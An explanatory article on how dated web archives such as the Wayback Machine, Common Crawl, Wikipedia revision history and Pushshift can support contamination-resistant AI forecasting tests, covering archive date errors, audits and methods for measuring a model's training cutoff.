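# Using Dated Web Archives to Build Contamination-Resistant AI Evaluations

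## How AI tests are spoiled and what a dated archive adds

A dated web archive is a collection of saved web pages or posts, each marked with the time someone wrote it or the time a crawler (a program that automatically visits and downloads pages) saved it. Most of these archives were built for historians, journalists and social scientists, but people who test AI systems now use them too. Many tests of AI models go wrong because the model has had access to something it should not have seen, and a dated copy is evidence of what anyone could have read by a given day.

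### Two ways to know who won the World Cup

In November 2022, the question "Who will win the 2022 World Cup?" called for a forecast. After Argentina lost its opening match to Saudi Arabia, a sensible person might have lowered their estimate of the team's chances, but Argentina won the tournament in December. A large language model asked the same question today names Argentina with near-certainty because, as Ye, Dineen and colleagues point out in *HINDCAST* (2026), its training data includes write-ups of the tournament. Telling the model to imagine that it is still November 2022 does not remove that information from its weights, the numbers adjusted during training that store what the model has learned.

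Now suppose the model's training ended in the summer of 2022, so it holds no trace of the result, but it can search the web. It looks for articles about the favourites and finds a report of the final, or a real preview from November 2022 on a page where the publisher has since added a sidebar about Argentina's victory. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) lists sidebars, comments and silent updates among the ways later news gets onto pages that look old. Later news can also reach a model without search, through the system prompt, a block of standing instructions that developers often put in front of every conversation. The paper cites a report that the system prompt for Anthropic's Claude app mentioned the presidential inauguration of January 2025, although the model's stated knowledge ended in November 2024.

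An answer can reach a model through training or through what the model reads during the test. Either way, the test measures recall or reading, but the score looks like foresight. The training problem also gets worse over time because each new model learns from more recent data, which may include the answers to questions that were safe to use on last year's models.

The same problems affect tests outside forecasting. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with known answers, in a subject such as mathematics or programming. If someone posts the questions and solutions on a public page, a model may learn them in training, or a model with a browser may find the page during the test.

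### Terms

Papers in this field tend to use "leakage" for everything just described, but it helps to distinguish two problems because their remedies differ. *Contamination* is the presence of test questions, or their answers, in a model's training data. *Leakage* is information from after the forecast date reaching the model during testing. The *forecast date*, written t0, is the past date on which the forecast is supposed to be made. In the World Cup example, t0 might be 23 November 2022, the day after the Saudi match.

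A model's *training cutoff* is the date at which its training data ends. The *stated cutoff* is the date the developer announces, and the *measured cutoff* is the date after which testers find that the model's knowledge of events drops off. The two can differ. Paleka and colleagues describe stated cutoffs as closer to a guideline than a guarantee, because developers publish them to warn users about stale answers, not to help anyone separate training data from test data. A stated cutoff may also cover only the first and largest stage of training, while data from later stages, such as users' preferences between answers, adds a little newer information. The release date is a safer limit because developers seldom change a version's weights after release, but using it rules out every question that resolved between the cutoff and the release.

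A *backtest*, also called pastcasting, hindcasting or retrospective forecasting, is a forecasting test on events that have already resolved. The tester picks a past date, t0, tries to restrict the model to what was available then, asks the question and grades the reply at once. In a *live benchmark*, the tester asks about events that have not happened yet and waits for the outcomes. Paleka and colleagues call this method the gold standard. Its advantage is that no web page or training set can contain an outcome that has not happened yet. But the wait can last months or years, so a developer who wants to know whether this week's change improved the system cannot use it.

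Backtests are attractive for that reason. Their weakness is that the live web has changed since t0, because publishers rewrite pages and search engines re-index them. A tester can get round this by using a dated archive to build a *frozen archive*, a fixed set of dated documents that the model searches instead of the live web. Ye and colleagues did this with Reddit posts, letting the model retrieve only those written before t0.

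### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure of a probability forecast is the Brier score, the mean squared gap between forecast and outcome. For N yes-or-no questions it is

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

where pᵢ is the probability that the forecaster gave to "yes" on question i, and yᵢ is 1 if the answer turned out to be yes and 0 if it turned out to be no. Lower is better. Zero is perfect, and 1 means total confidence in the wrong answer every time.

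Here are three invented forecasts for "Will Argentina win the 2022 World Cup?", with t0 set to the day after Argentina's match against Saudi Arabia. Argentina won the World Cup, so y = 1.

| Forecaster | Probability given | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A careful analyst | 0.15 | (0.15 − 1)² | 0.7225 |
| Someone who always says 50% | 0.50 | (0.50 − 1)² | 0.25 |
| A model trained on reports of the final | 0.99 | (0.99 − 1)² | 0.0001 |

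The analyst comes last, which is unfair on a single question, but the score is only informative over many. Suppose the analyst is right about the odds, so that events like this one happen 15% of the time. Then the analyst's score will average 0.15 × 0.7225 + 0.85 × 0.0225, or 0.1275, much better than the 0.25 that a constant forecast of 50% always earns. More generally, if the true chance is q, the expected score for a forecast p is q(p − 1)² + (1 − q)p². Its slope with respect to p is 2(p − q), so it is lowest at p = q, and forecasters can't expect to improve their score by reporting something other than their honest estimate.

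A model that has learned a question's outcome gets a Brier score close to zero on that question, and a modest number of such questions can swamp the differences researchers want to measure. Ye and colleagues tested nine open-weight models (ones whose weights anyone can download) on 216 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, with and without access to their Reddit archive. Qwen3-32B had the largest proportional gain from access, with its Brier score falling from 0.234 to 0.179. That is a substantial improvement for a forecaster, but a model that recalled the outcomes of just under a quarter of the questions, and forecast the rest no better than before, would show the same drop. The average score alone cannot distinguish the two cases, so researchers need other evidence that the model had not already learned the answers.

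### The archives

The best-known source is the Wayback Machine, run by the Internet Archive, a nonprofit library in San Francisco that has been saving web pages since 1996. The Internet Archive's *One Trillion Web Pages Archived* (2025) reports that the collection passed one trillion pages in October 2025. Edwards (2026), who manages the library's infrastructure, says it captures 800 million pages a day. The address of every copy contains a fourteen-digit code for the year, month, day, hour, minute and second of the crawl. In an example from the Internet Archive's *Using the Wayback Machine*, the code 20000229123340 marks a copy of Yahoo's home page from 29 February 2000 at 12:33:40.

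Testers need to check that code because, when a reader follows a link from one archived page to another and the archive has no copy from the same date, the Wayback Machine supplies the nearest one it has, which may be later. If it has no copy at all, it looks for the page on the live web. Either substitution can leak later information into a backtest. The service also has no full-text search, so a tester generally needs to know a page's address beforehand. Coverage is patchy too. Baker and Kadiyala (2026), in *A System for Dynamically Tracking Content Moderation on Reddit*, cite earlier work that found gaps of months to over a year between copies of Reddit community pages, even for popular communities.

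Common Crawl, a nonprofit that Gil Elbaz founded in 2007, gives away more than ten petabytes of crawl data going back to 2008. It publishes a new crawl about once a month and counts 2.16 billion pages in the one for October 2026. A crawl takes weeks (the July 2026 one ran from the 7th to the 25th), so the label on a monthly release is only a rough date. Common Crawl stores pages in a standard format called WARC, short for Web ARChive, which keeps the server's full response and a more precise timestamp for each capture. Nobody alters the files once they are written.

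Common Crawl also matters to testers because AI developers train on it. A 2024 Mozilla Foundation study cited by Common Crawl looked at 47 large language models from 2019 to 2023 and found that developers had used filtered Common Crawl data to train at least 64% of them. A benchmark question that appears in a monthly crawl is therefore in a source that models learn from, though filtering may have kept that page out of a particular model's training data.

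A monthly schedule suits news badly, and in 2016 Common Crawl started CC-News, a separate, continuing crawl of news sites that releases files daily. The file names include the date (Common Crawl, *News Dataset Available*, 2016). One early file is stamped 20160926211809, in the same year-to-second order as the Wayback code. In *INFINI-NEWS Corpus*, Lazzaroni, Lasser and Solovev (2026) extracted the text of 1.36 billion articles from these files, covering 133,565 hostnames from August 2016 to April 2026. Each record has one column for the capture time and another for the *publication date*, the date that the page gives for itself, where they could extract it. Keeping the two dates separate matters because a page can misstate its own date or keep its original date through later edits.

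Wikipedia's software keeps earlier versions of each article. The "View history" tab lists them with the editor's name or network address and the date and time of the edit, by default in Coordinated Universal Time, according to Wikipedia's *Help:Page history*. That time is when the editor saved the text, not when a crawler copied it. A tester can therefore open the article on the 2022 World Cup as it stood on 23 November 2022. For larger-scale work, the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts Wikipedia, offers complete copies of its public wikis for download. The files with every revision of every page expand to several terabytes of text, according to Wikipedia's database download page.

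The last collection, Jason Baumgartner's Pushshift, contains conversations from the discussion site Reddit. The project began collecting posts in 2015 and reached back to the site's beginnings in 2005. *The Pushshift Reddit Dataset* (Baumgartner, Zannettou and colleagues, 2020) reports about 652 million submissions (posts that open a thread) and 5.6 billion comments up to April 2019, stored in monthly files with one record per line. Each record has fields for when the user posted, when Pushshift retrieved the post, and whether and when the user edited it. All three matter because Pushshift copied the earliest posts long after users wrote them, and its vote counts date from retrieval, not posting.

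Reddit cut off Pushshift on 1 May 2023, according to Archive Team, a volunteer preservation group. The service is now named after the Network Contagion Research Institute, and the terms in Pushshift's *NCRI Reddit Access* allow only Reddit moderators to use it. Monthly files still circulate through Academic Torrents, a file-sharing service for research data, where *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026) obtained its Reddit posts from 2008. The archive that Ye and colleagues built covers newer months, from January 2024 to January 2026.

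### Three jobs for an archive

An archive might help a tester check a model's cutoff. The stated date is a developer's word, and dated text gives something to test it against: take material from successive months and see where the model's familiarity with it gives out. The question to answer is *up to what date does this model know what was public?*

A dated archive might help detect contamination. The tester starts from a benchmark and asks whether a question or its answer was in public text before the model's training ended, and whether the model learned it. An archive can settle only whether the text was public, and only if it has a copy. The capture date shows that the text was public by that day, but not how much earlier it appeared. Only tests on the model, or access to its training data, can show whether the model learned the text.

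A dated archive might also support a backtest by standing in for the web as it was at t0. The tester then has to ask whether a forecaster on that date could have read everything the model is reading now. Even if the answer is strictly yes, the model may have learned the outcomes in training, because a frozen archive controls only what the model retrieves. Ye and colleagues addressed this by choosing only models released before the period their questions cover. A tester who wants to run a newer model on the same questions must first establish its training cutoff.

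## Choosing an archive and testing its dates

All three jobs depend on the date attached to a stored copy. The most reliable date is the *capture date*, when an archive's crawler saved the page. If the copy is accurate, its text appeared no later than that date, and possibly much earlier. Comparing two captures narrows the range. If a copy from 3 March lacks a sentence and a copy from 20 March has it, the sentence appeared between those dates.

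A page may have existed even if the archive has no copy of it. The Internet Archive's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2026) checked 5.4 million web addresses that the Pew Research Center had sampled for a study of dead links. The Wayback Machine had copies of 72%. Another 18% were live but had never been saved, and the rest were both dead and unsaved. Causes of such gaps include paywalls, late discovery and sites that block crawlers. The 72% figure probably overstates coverage for a tester's purposes, because the sample came partly from Common Crawl, whose recent data the Wayback Machine has absorbed, and because a page counted as archived however late it was copied.

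A page missing from the archive can do more harm in a search for contamination than in a backtest, where it only deprives the model of evidence. A benchmark's answers may have been online for years at an address that no crawler visited, so their absence from the archive can mislead researchers into thinking they were never public.

### Publication date or capture date

Suppose a newspaper publishes an article on 1 January about a strike. On 10 January an editor adds that the union has accepted an offer, but leaves the original date at the top. An archive's crawler saves the page once, on 12 January. A tester wants a model to forecast, as of 5 January, whether the strike will end that month.

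Filtering by publication date lets the article through, because 1 January is before 5 January, and the model reads about the settlement. Filtering by capture date excludes the article, because it wasn't captured until 12 January, and the model loses a report that anyone could have read on 5 January. The tester needs the original version, which the archive doesn't have. A second capture, on 3 January, would have preserved it.

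| Captures in the archive | Filter by publication date | Filter by capture date |
|---|---|---|
| 12 January only | The model reads the edited article | The model reads nothing |
| 3 and 12 January | The result depends on which copy the tester takes | The model reads the article as it stood on 3 January |

In general, a publication-date filter leaks later information when a page is dated on or before t0 but was edited between t0 and its capture. A capture-date filter excludes every article published before t0 but first captured after t0, even if the article was never edited.

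Edits of this kind are common. In *The Times They Are A-Changin'*, Tsoukaladelis, Kondracki and colleagues followed 608,723 articles from US news publishers over nine months and found that 27.39% changed after publication. Fewer than 5% of the changed articles carried an editor's note or other explicit correction. In one case, three paragraphs disappeared from a New York Times article on interest rates after about two months, and the only sign of the change was a new timestamp. A publication-date filter can catch an edit if the publisher updates the timestamp but not if it keeps the original date, so the same edit can leak from one news site and not from another.

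Many edits also add new information. *NewsEdits* (2022), a study of successive versions of news articles, found events in 43.5% of edited sentence pairs, compared with 31.4% of unchanged sentences. When an edited sentence contained an event, the event differed between versions 37.1% of the time.

As a rough estimate, if 1,000 articles were published before t0 but captured after it, and they changed at the rate Tsoukaladelis and colleagues found, a publication-date filter would admit all 1,000, including up to about 274 with altered text. Many of those alterations would be harmless or predate t0. A capture-date filter would reject all 1,000, including at least 726 that never changed. Most of the rejected articles would come from the last days before t0, when the news is often most useful to a forecaster.

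Which error is worse depends on what the tester is trying to show. If the claim is that a model forecasts well, leakage is worse because it inflates the score, while missing evidence usually lowers it. But if the tester compares the model with human forecasts or market prices from t0, missing evidence makes the comparison unfair to the model, since those forecasters and traders had read the morning's news. A tester can sometimes avoid both errors by moving the forecast date to 12 January, when the edited article becomes legitimate evidence. This works only if the question was still open then and the article does not already answer it.

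### How the archives compare

The less often an archive captures a page, the older the newest copy that passes a capture-date filter will tend to be. If a crawler visits a page every 30 days, the newest usable copy is 15 days old on average and 30 at most. Common Crawl's releases are monthly, so they can't improve on these figures, and a given page may not appear in every release. *Common Crawl Time Ranges*, on the blog Skeptric, lists the first and last capture in each release, which helps when choosing one.

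The Wayback Machine may save a major news site's homepage dozens of times a day and never save an obscure page. Its capture rate also changes over time. Gizmodo reported that Nieman Lab, a journalism research outlet, counted captures of 100 major news homepages in 2025 and found 1.2 million from 1 January to 15 May but 148,628 from 17 May to 1 October. The average fell from about 89 a day per site to about 11. Mark Graham, the Wayback Machine's director, confirmed that some archiving projects had broken down in May. beSpacific's *Way Back Machine and delayed indexing of pages* (2025) reproduces a message in which he added that indexing had fallen behind archiving, so some saved pages did not yet appear and others had disappeared from view. He said that no copies were being lost. A page that is missing from a search may therefore appear in a later one.

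CC-News is quicker than the monthly crawl, but its dates need some care. Liu (2021), in *[CC-NEWS] Time of Crawling vs Time of Posting*, asked Common Crawl's mailing list how old an article might be when the crawler reached it. Common Crawl's Sebastian Nagel replied that the crawler follows news feeds and site maps and skips items more than 30 days old. Old pages can still get in if the feed gives no date or a wrong one. The crawler returns to a busy feed every 90 minutes but may wait up to 90 days to revisit a quiet one, so an article posted just after a visit could be too old by the next and never enter the collection. Another reply in the thread described CC-News as a sample that isn't guaranteed to include any particular article.

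The size of that sample also changes from year to year. *INFINI-NEWS Corpus* contains 201.9 million articles from 2022 and 120.3 million from 2025. A model may score worse on questions from 2025 simply because it was trained on less text from that year.

Wikipedia's revision history has no capture delay, and its stored text is dependable. However, *Bringing Web Time Travel to MediaWiki* (2014), a study of the software behind Wikipedia, found that old revisions could display the current versions of embedded images, scripts and stylesheets. For example, an old article with a results map might show today's map. Testers can avoid this by using only the revision's text.

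| Archive | What the date records | Breadth | Frequency and delay | Later changes or removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wayback Machine | Capture of each file; parts of one page can differ | Very wide, with gaps | Many times a day to never | Copies can drop out of view; displayed pages can change |
| Common Crawl, monthly | Capture of each page | Billions of pages per crawl | About monthly at best | Nobody alters the files once written |
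| CC-News | Capture, with the page's own date alongside in *INFINI-NEWS Corpus* | A sample of news sites | Feed visits every 90 minutes to 90 days | Original files stay as written; later releases of *INFINI-NEWS Corpus* may omit publishers who object |
| Wikipedia history | The moment an editor saved the text | Wikipedia only | Every saved edit, without delay | Administrators can hide revisions; displayed images may be current |
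| Pushshift | Posting, retrieval and any known edit | Reddit only | Years late for the earliest posts | Downloaded files stay fixed, but hold the text as it stood at retrieval |

An archive's own staff can also change its contents. In February 2026, Wikipedia editors found evidence that the operator of archive.today, a popular service unconnected with the Internet Archive, had altered some stored pages. *English Wikipedia deprecates archive.today after DDoS against blog, altered content* (Mitchsavl, 2026) reports that the operator had replaced one of their own aliases with the name of a blogger they were in a dispute with. English Wikipedia, which linked to the service almost 700,000 times, decided to remove the links. Nobody has shown that the alterations went beyond this dispute, but a tester has no good way to rule that out for the rest of the collection.

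Outsiders have difficulty checking whether an archived page has changed, even when the archive is honest. The standard method is to check whether the page's hash, a short code computed from a file's contents, stays the same. For *Hashes are not suitable to verify fixity of the public archived web* (2023), Aturban, Klein and colleagues downloaded 16,627 archived pages from 17 archives 39 times each over 442 days. They expected one hash per page, but 88.45% of the pages produced more than one. Most of this variation is not evidence of tampering, because banners change, scripts run differently and an archive may fetch a different copy of an image. An outsider can therefore learn very little from a changed hash. The practical answer is for testers to save the text they used and hash their own copy, so that others can at least rerun the same test.

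### Why a replayed page can show the wrong day

A web page is usually made up of several files. The main file holds the page's structure and often its text, and the browser fetches images, stylesheets and scripts from other addresses. The Wayback Machine saves each file separately, with its own timestamp. When someone opens an archived page, the replay software loads the copy of each part dated closest to the main file, whether earlier or later, as it does for linked pages. The date at the top of the screen applies only to the main file.

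A gap between the capture dates of a page's files can matter a great deal for news, though it hardly matters for a logo. Many sites now send a nearly empty main file plus a script that fetches the headlines. The Internet Archive's usual crawler does not run scripts, so it may save the main file on one day and the headlines months later, or not at all.

*Right HTML, Wrong JSON* (Weigle, Nelson and colleagues, 2023) traced this problem on CNN's homepage, which began loading most of its content this way in April 2015. A copy dated 1 November 2015 displays stories from 6 January 2016 below the main headline. A backtest that used this copy with a forecast date in November would give the model news from January, even though the capture date is valid. From 23 May 2015 to 21 July 2016, 14,178 of 17,017 captures (83%) had second-tier stories more than 48 hours away from the page's date. The largest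 gap was 90 days. The main headline could also be wrong. In a sample of 600 copies from September 2015 to July 2016, 45 displayed the same main headline.

The problem shrank once the archive began saving the headline files more often. From July 2016 to September 2022, only 0.3% of captures were off by more than 48 hours. However, 9% were off by more than six hours, an error large enough that it could spoil a question about the next day's news. These figures cover one homepage. Weigle and colleagues saw similar behaviour on the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's site but did not measure it, and they suspect many other sites have the same fault.

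Replay can also pull in material from outside the archive. The Internet Archive acknowledged in *Wayback Machine Playback… now with Timestamps!* (2017) that an old page might include images from the current web. It also introduced a panel, "About this capture", which lists the time difference for each image, script, stylesheet and frame. The panel is useful, but Weigle and colleagues found that it omits the data files that carried CNN's headlines. Graham told the journalist Craig Silverman that replay gathers objects archived at different times, and Silverman advises that body text usually, but not always, comes from the main file.

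It is safer to skip the replay and read the main file as the crawler received it. The Wayback Machine can return this file without fetching the page's other parts, and a tester can read Common Crawl's files directly. Each text then has a single capture time. Aturban and colleagues caution that some archives modify even these raw copies, and not every archive offers them. The raw file will be almost empty if scripts supplied the content, but that is easy to detect. Once CNN loaded every section by script, its main file contained no more than 15 words that looked like ordinary text. A tester can discard such pages or look for a copy made by a crawler that runs a full browser. Those crawlers save a page's parts together, but they are too slow for whole sites.

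### Sites that interfere with their own copies

The errors described so far are accidents of crawling and replay, but a website's owner can also cause errors on purpose. Kirchner, Tsoukaladelis and colleagues (2025), in *The Power to Never Be Wrong*, set up their own websites and asked eight public archives to save them. They found that a site can recognise an archive's crawler and serve it something different from what ordinary readers see, so the stored copy is false from the start. A site can also include code that changes how the copy displays after the archive has saved it.

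All eight archives were vulnerable to at least one form of interference. Seven, including the Wayback Machine, were vulnerable to changes after capture. The exception was archive.today, which strips out active code when it saves a page. This protects its copies from interference by the sites it archives, but not by its own operator.

Kirchner and colleagues used pages they controlled to show what a site could do, but did not measure how often real publishers do it. For most news articles, the risk seems small compared with that of ordinary editing. It deserves more attention when a page's owner has a stake in the result, as a company might if a forecasting question depended on its past statements. Reading the raw text without running the page's scripts should avoid changes made when the page is displayed, but it does not protect against false content served to the crawler. Comparing the page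 with a copy from a second archive is the better check for that.

Most of the defences the paper proposes are for archives to adopt. It recommends that archives apply browser security rules consistently across all their pages, so that stored code cannot load outside material, and improve how they rewrite that code. It also recommends that they give new copies unpredictable addresses and run crawlers from varied networks, so that sites cannot single them out as easily. Seven of the eight archives replied when the researchers contacted them in April 2025, and Perma.cc, a service run by Harvard's Library Innovation Lab, has already released fixes.

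### Auditing an archive's dates

Before relying on an archive, a tester can measure how often its dates fail. The audit should cover the documents that the chosen filter admits for a given t0, since the model will read these. A document counts as an error if it contains text that became public after t0.

The tester can start with a random sample of perhaps 300 documents, drawn from every source the model will use. Adding extra documents published just before t0 makes sense because *NewsEdits* found that early versions of articles change heavily, with roughly 20% of sentences edited and 10% added. The tester then has to weight the results so that those extra documents don't count for too much.

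For each document, the tester should record the page's own date and the capture time, then look for the same address in other archives. Software called a Memento aggregator does this by collecting lists of captures from many archives. If a capture is earlier than the page's stated date, either that date is wrong or someone has updated it. A copy from before t0 is more useful, because the tester can compare it with the text the model would see and read any changes. Two archives that agree may not be independent. For example, the Wayback Machine's copy may have come from Common Crawl, in which case both copies come from a single visit to the page.

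When archives have no copy of a page, other evidence can help date it. *Carbon Dating The Web* (SalahEldeen and Nelson, 2013) describes a tool that estimated a page's age from sources such as its first archived copy, its first mention on Twitter and the modification date reported by its server. On 1,200 pages whose creation dates had been checked by hand, the tool produced an estimate for 75.90% and the correct date for 32.78%. These results suggest that many pages will remain undated whatever the tester tries. Some of the services the tool used have since closed.

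The next step is to search the text for things that nobody could have known at t0, such as later dates, answers to the test questions, and new names. New names work especially well. The World Health Organization announced the name "COVID-19" on 11 February 2020, so an article dated January 2020 that uses it must have been edited later or misdated. *INFINI-NEWS Corpus* has a public index for finding exact phrases, and its separate date columns make the comparison simple. A person needs to read the hits, because a genuine article from January can mention an election due in November. The search will also miss some errors, such as deleted paragraphs, even though a deletion may let the model infer that a story fell through.

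Suppose the tester can settle 240 of the 300 documents, and six of those contain later text. The error rate among settled documents is 6/240, or 2.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.2% to 5.3%. The report should list the other 60 as unsettled, because leaving them out could hide most of the uncertainty. The error rate for the whole sample could be anywhere from 2%, if all 60 are clean, to 22%, if they all contain later text.

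Even at a rate of 2.5%, a model that retrieves 20 documents for each question has about a 40% chance (1 − 0.975²⁰) of retrieving at least one that contains later text, if errors are independent. Most of those documents will not give away the answer, so the tester should also count the ones that do. In the same audit, the tester can estimate how much usable material the filter excludes by sampling rejected documents and counting how many have a copy elsewhere from before t0 that the model could safely have read.

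## Checking a model's training cutoff

A tester with a sound archive still needs to know which events a model may have learned about in training. People who train a model only on old text know where its data ends. For any other model, a tester must either trust the developer's stated cutoff or measure it.

### The dates that developers give

Developers publish up to three dates for a model. The end of training data is the date of the newest text in the training set. The end of reliable knowledge, usually earlier, is the date up to which the developer expects good answers. The release date is when people could first use the model.

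Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) compiled these dates for ten models in *FinCutBench*. Anthropic says that Claude Haiku 4.5's knowledge is reliable through February 2025 and that its training data runs through July 2025. It released the model in October 2025. A tester who took February as the cutoff and asked about events in April would be testing the model on a period its training data covers.

Other developers give less detail. OpenAI gives 30 April 2026 as the cutoff for GPT-6 Astra, but notes in a separate summary of the training data that some material may have been collected as late as 6 August. Google gives March 2026 for Gemini 3.8 Flash and adds that coverage of some subjects stops in January 2025. Li and colleagues found no cutoff of any kind for four models in Alibaba's Qwen family.

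Paleka and colleagues warn against treating a stated cutoff as a guarantee. They add that developers don't share a definition of the term and that some, such as Mistral, publish no date. A model can also behave as if its cutoff were earlier than it is. A version of GPT-4o from August 2024 gave its cutoff as October 2023, in line with OpenAI's documentation, and answered that it knew of no 2023 meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping. When the researchers changed the system prompt to give a cutoff of November 2023, the same model answered that the two had met in San Francisco on 15 November. The second answer suggests that the model's training data covered the meeting, though Paleka and colleagues concede that it may be a guess, because newspapers were already discussing a November visit in October. A single correct answer about a foreseeable event is weak evidence, so the methods below use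 hundreds or thousands of documents or questions.

### Predicting successive versions of a document

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). It tends to give higher probabilities to text it saw in training, or to very similar text. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) uses this tendency to find which version of a document best matches a model's training data.

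Their measure is perplexity. For a text of n tokens it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the i-th token, given the tokens before it. If the model gives every token a probability of one in ten, the perplexity is 10. Lower perplexity means that the text surprised the model less.

For their main test set, WikiSpan, Cheng and colleagues took about 5,000 of Wikipedia's most edited articles and collected the version of each that stood at monthly intervals from April 2016 to April 2023. The procedure then runs as follows:

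1. Compute the model's perplexity on the first 512 tokens of every version.
2. For each month, discard the highest and lowest 2.5% of the results, which removes oddities such as a page that briefly became a redirect, and average the rest.
3. Rescale the monthly averages to run from 0 to 1, so that the curves of different models can share a chart.
4. Take the month with the lowest value as the model's "effective cutoff" for Wikipedia.

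Because the articles stay the same and only their wording changes, differences in subject matter can't explain the curve. The method needs no questions or grading, and the results held up with as few as 100 articles. But it needs token probabilities, which developers of closed models often withhold.

The method worked well on Pythia, GPT-Neo and GPT-J, three open models trained on a public collection called the Pile. Perplexity was lowest on Wikipedia text from March 2020, the date of the Pile's Wikipedia copy. Cheng and colleagues also tested the models on New York Times articles, 500 for each month from January 2016 to July 2020, and perplexity rose in early 2020, when the Pile's web data ends. The newspaper test is slightly less reliable because the researchers sorted the articles by publication date but took the text from later crawls, so an edited article could carry later wording into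 an earlier month.

Some newer models best matched versions of Wikipedia that were years older than their latest training data. RedPajama's training data included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but the model's perplexity was lowest on versions from 2019. FalconRW was trained on a web collection running to February 2023, from which its developers had excluded Wikipedia's own site. The model still learned Wikipedia articles, and its perplexity was lowest on versions from around January 2020.

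To find out why, Cheng and colleagues indexed nearly four trillion tokens of training data from several models. For each Wikipedia article, they retrieved the ten closest matches and compared them with every monthly version of the article. They counted a match if its wording differed from at least one version by less than 20%, and assigned it to the month it resembled most.

"Dated Data: Tracing Knowledge Cutoffs in Large Language Models" identifies two reasons a model's knowledge can be older than its stated training cutoff. First, new Common Crawl releases contain a lot of old text, because other websites copy Wikipedia articles and don't update them for years. A release from 2023 can include versions of an article going back to 2016. Over 80% of the Wikipedia text in RedPajama's training data predated 2023, even though the data also included a recent copy of Wikipedia. Second, developers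 try to remove duplicates from training data but miss many of them. Two copies of the article on the Qing dynasty survived in FalconRW's data because their footnote numbers differed by one, and an article on Adam Sandler appeared ten times in RedPajama's. Old versions therefore outnumbered the new one, and the model learned them better.

A tester therefore cannot treat the month of lowest perplexity as the end of the training data. RedPajama's training data included text from 2023. Anyone who took 2019 as its cutoff would have treated three years of events as unseen, even though the training data covered many of them.

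### The year implied by a verb

van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, devised a much shorter test that also uses token probabilities. They gave a model the opening words "In 1960 there" and checked whether it favoured a past-tense verb ("was", "were") or a present or future one ("is", "are", "will"). They repeated this for each year from 1950 to 2050. The first year in which the past tense becomes less likely than the alternatives is the model's implied current year.

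They tried the verb test on 13 base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. The year it implied missed the end of the training data by about 10 months on average, compared with 2.71 years for the perplexity method. The comparison is a little unfair to the perplexity method, because Cheng and colleagues used it in *Dated Data* to find the version of a resource that a model knows best. Still, testers usually want to know when the training data ends, and the verb test estimated that much more accurately.

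These estimates are imprecise, though. Adding a month to the prompt reduced the average error only to nine months, and OLMo2-7B's cutoff was estimated as January 2029 when its data ended in December 2023. Of the 13 yearly estimates, eight were too early and only one was too late, so a tester relying on them would more often accept contaminated questions than reject clean ones.

Asking a model for the current year works worse than the verb test. The base version of OLMo2-1B gave answers that averaged 2011 and varied widely across ten wordings of the question. After fine-tuning on example conversations, it answered 2023 to all ten, which happened to be right. But when van Adrichem and colleagues added 200 to every year in those conversations and fine-tuned the model again, it answered 2223. The reply mostly reflects the dates in the fine-tuning examples, while the verb test reflects the much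 larger amount of text from earlier training. A system prompt could easily change the year a model gave, but had little effect on the verb test in most of the models they tried.

### Asking about dated events

A tester without access to token probabilities can instead ask a model about events from successive dates and see where the correct answers stop. Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) built such a test in *LLMLagBench*, using news reports published between 2021 and 2025. They sampled about 80,000 reports, grouped them by story, and used a language model to draft some 8,400 questions. People then picked out 1,713 that nobody could have answered before the news broke, about seven for each week. A question about the date Disney announced Bob Iger's return as chief executive qualified, but one about the date of Cinco de Mayo did not.

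Pęzik and colleagues instructed each model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know. Another model, DeepSeek-V3, graded the answers from 0 to 2 for agreement with the reference answer, and its grades closely matched those of two human annotators. To find the cutoff, the researchers put the scores in date order and ran a changepoint algorithm called PELT. It divides the sequence into segments within which scores vary little, and penalizes each extra division to avoid splitting the data at every small fluctuation. The dates where the average score drops from one segment to the next are the candidate cutoffs.

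For xAI's Grok-4, the drop began in November 2024, the same month as its stated cutoff. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B dropped in September 2023, ten months before the stated cutoff the researchers list. Of the 35 models, 23 had a stated cutoff. Of these, 17 had their last drop before that date, three in the same month, and three after it. The models' own answers about their cutoffs were unreliable. GPT-OSS-120B's answer was September 2021.

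FinCutBench tests models on financial facts instead. It has 9,000 four-option multiple-choice questions, 200 for each month from January 2023 to September 2026. Half are in Chinese about Chinese markets, and half are in English about American markets. One question is on which of four trading days in August 2024 the S&P 500 had its lowest close. The model answers each question three times and must choose an option each time.

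Li and colleagues begin with the model's release month and the 12 months before it. They check whether accuracy in the earlier months is significantly higher than in the later months, and higher than the 25% that guessing would earn, with a correction for trying many dividing lines. If so, they fit a curve in three parts: a high level H up to month S, a straight decline, and a low level L from month B onwards. Between S and B, the fitted accuracy in month t is

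accuracy(t) = L + (H − L) × (B − t)/(B − S)

They try every permissible pair of S and B and keep the one with the smallest squared error. The B in that pair is the measured cutoff. Accuracy has already reached its low level in month B, so the last month with a clear sign of knowledge is usually the one before. They then redraw the questions at random 1,000 times, repeating the procedure each time, to see how much the measured cutoff varies.

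| Model | Stated cutoff | Measured cutoff | Middle 90% of redrawn dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | June 2026 | June 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16 February 2026 | June 2026 | March to June 2026 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026 | March 2026 | March to June 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | June 2026 | June 2026 | March to July 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | February 2025 | February 2025 | July 2024 to April 2025 |

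The two OpenAI models reached their low levels after their stated cutoffs, Astra two months later and Sol four months later. Both could still answer some questions from the months in between, though Sol's accuracy had been declining since November 2025, before its stated cutoff. June was the latest month the method could have returned for Sol, because OpenAI released the model in July and the curve must include at least two months at the low level. The Haiku 4.5 result is less reliable than the exact match suggests, because accuracy fell only from 37.0% in January to 27.2% in February, and fewer than half of the 1,000 redraws gave February again.

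A single cutoff date can also hide differences between subjects. Haiku 5.5 reached its low level in March 2026 on questions about overall market movements and in August on questions about economic data and policy. Li and colleagues found no decline on questions about individual share prices. A tester who plans to ask about elections should measure the cutoff with questions about politics rather than share prices.

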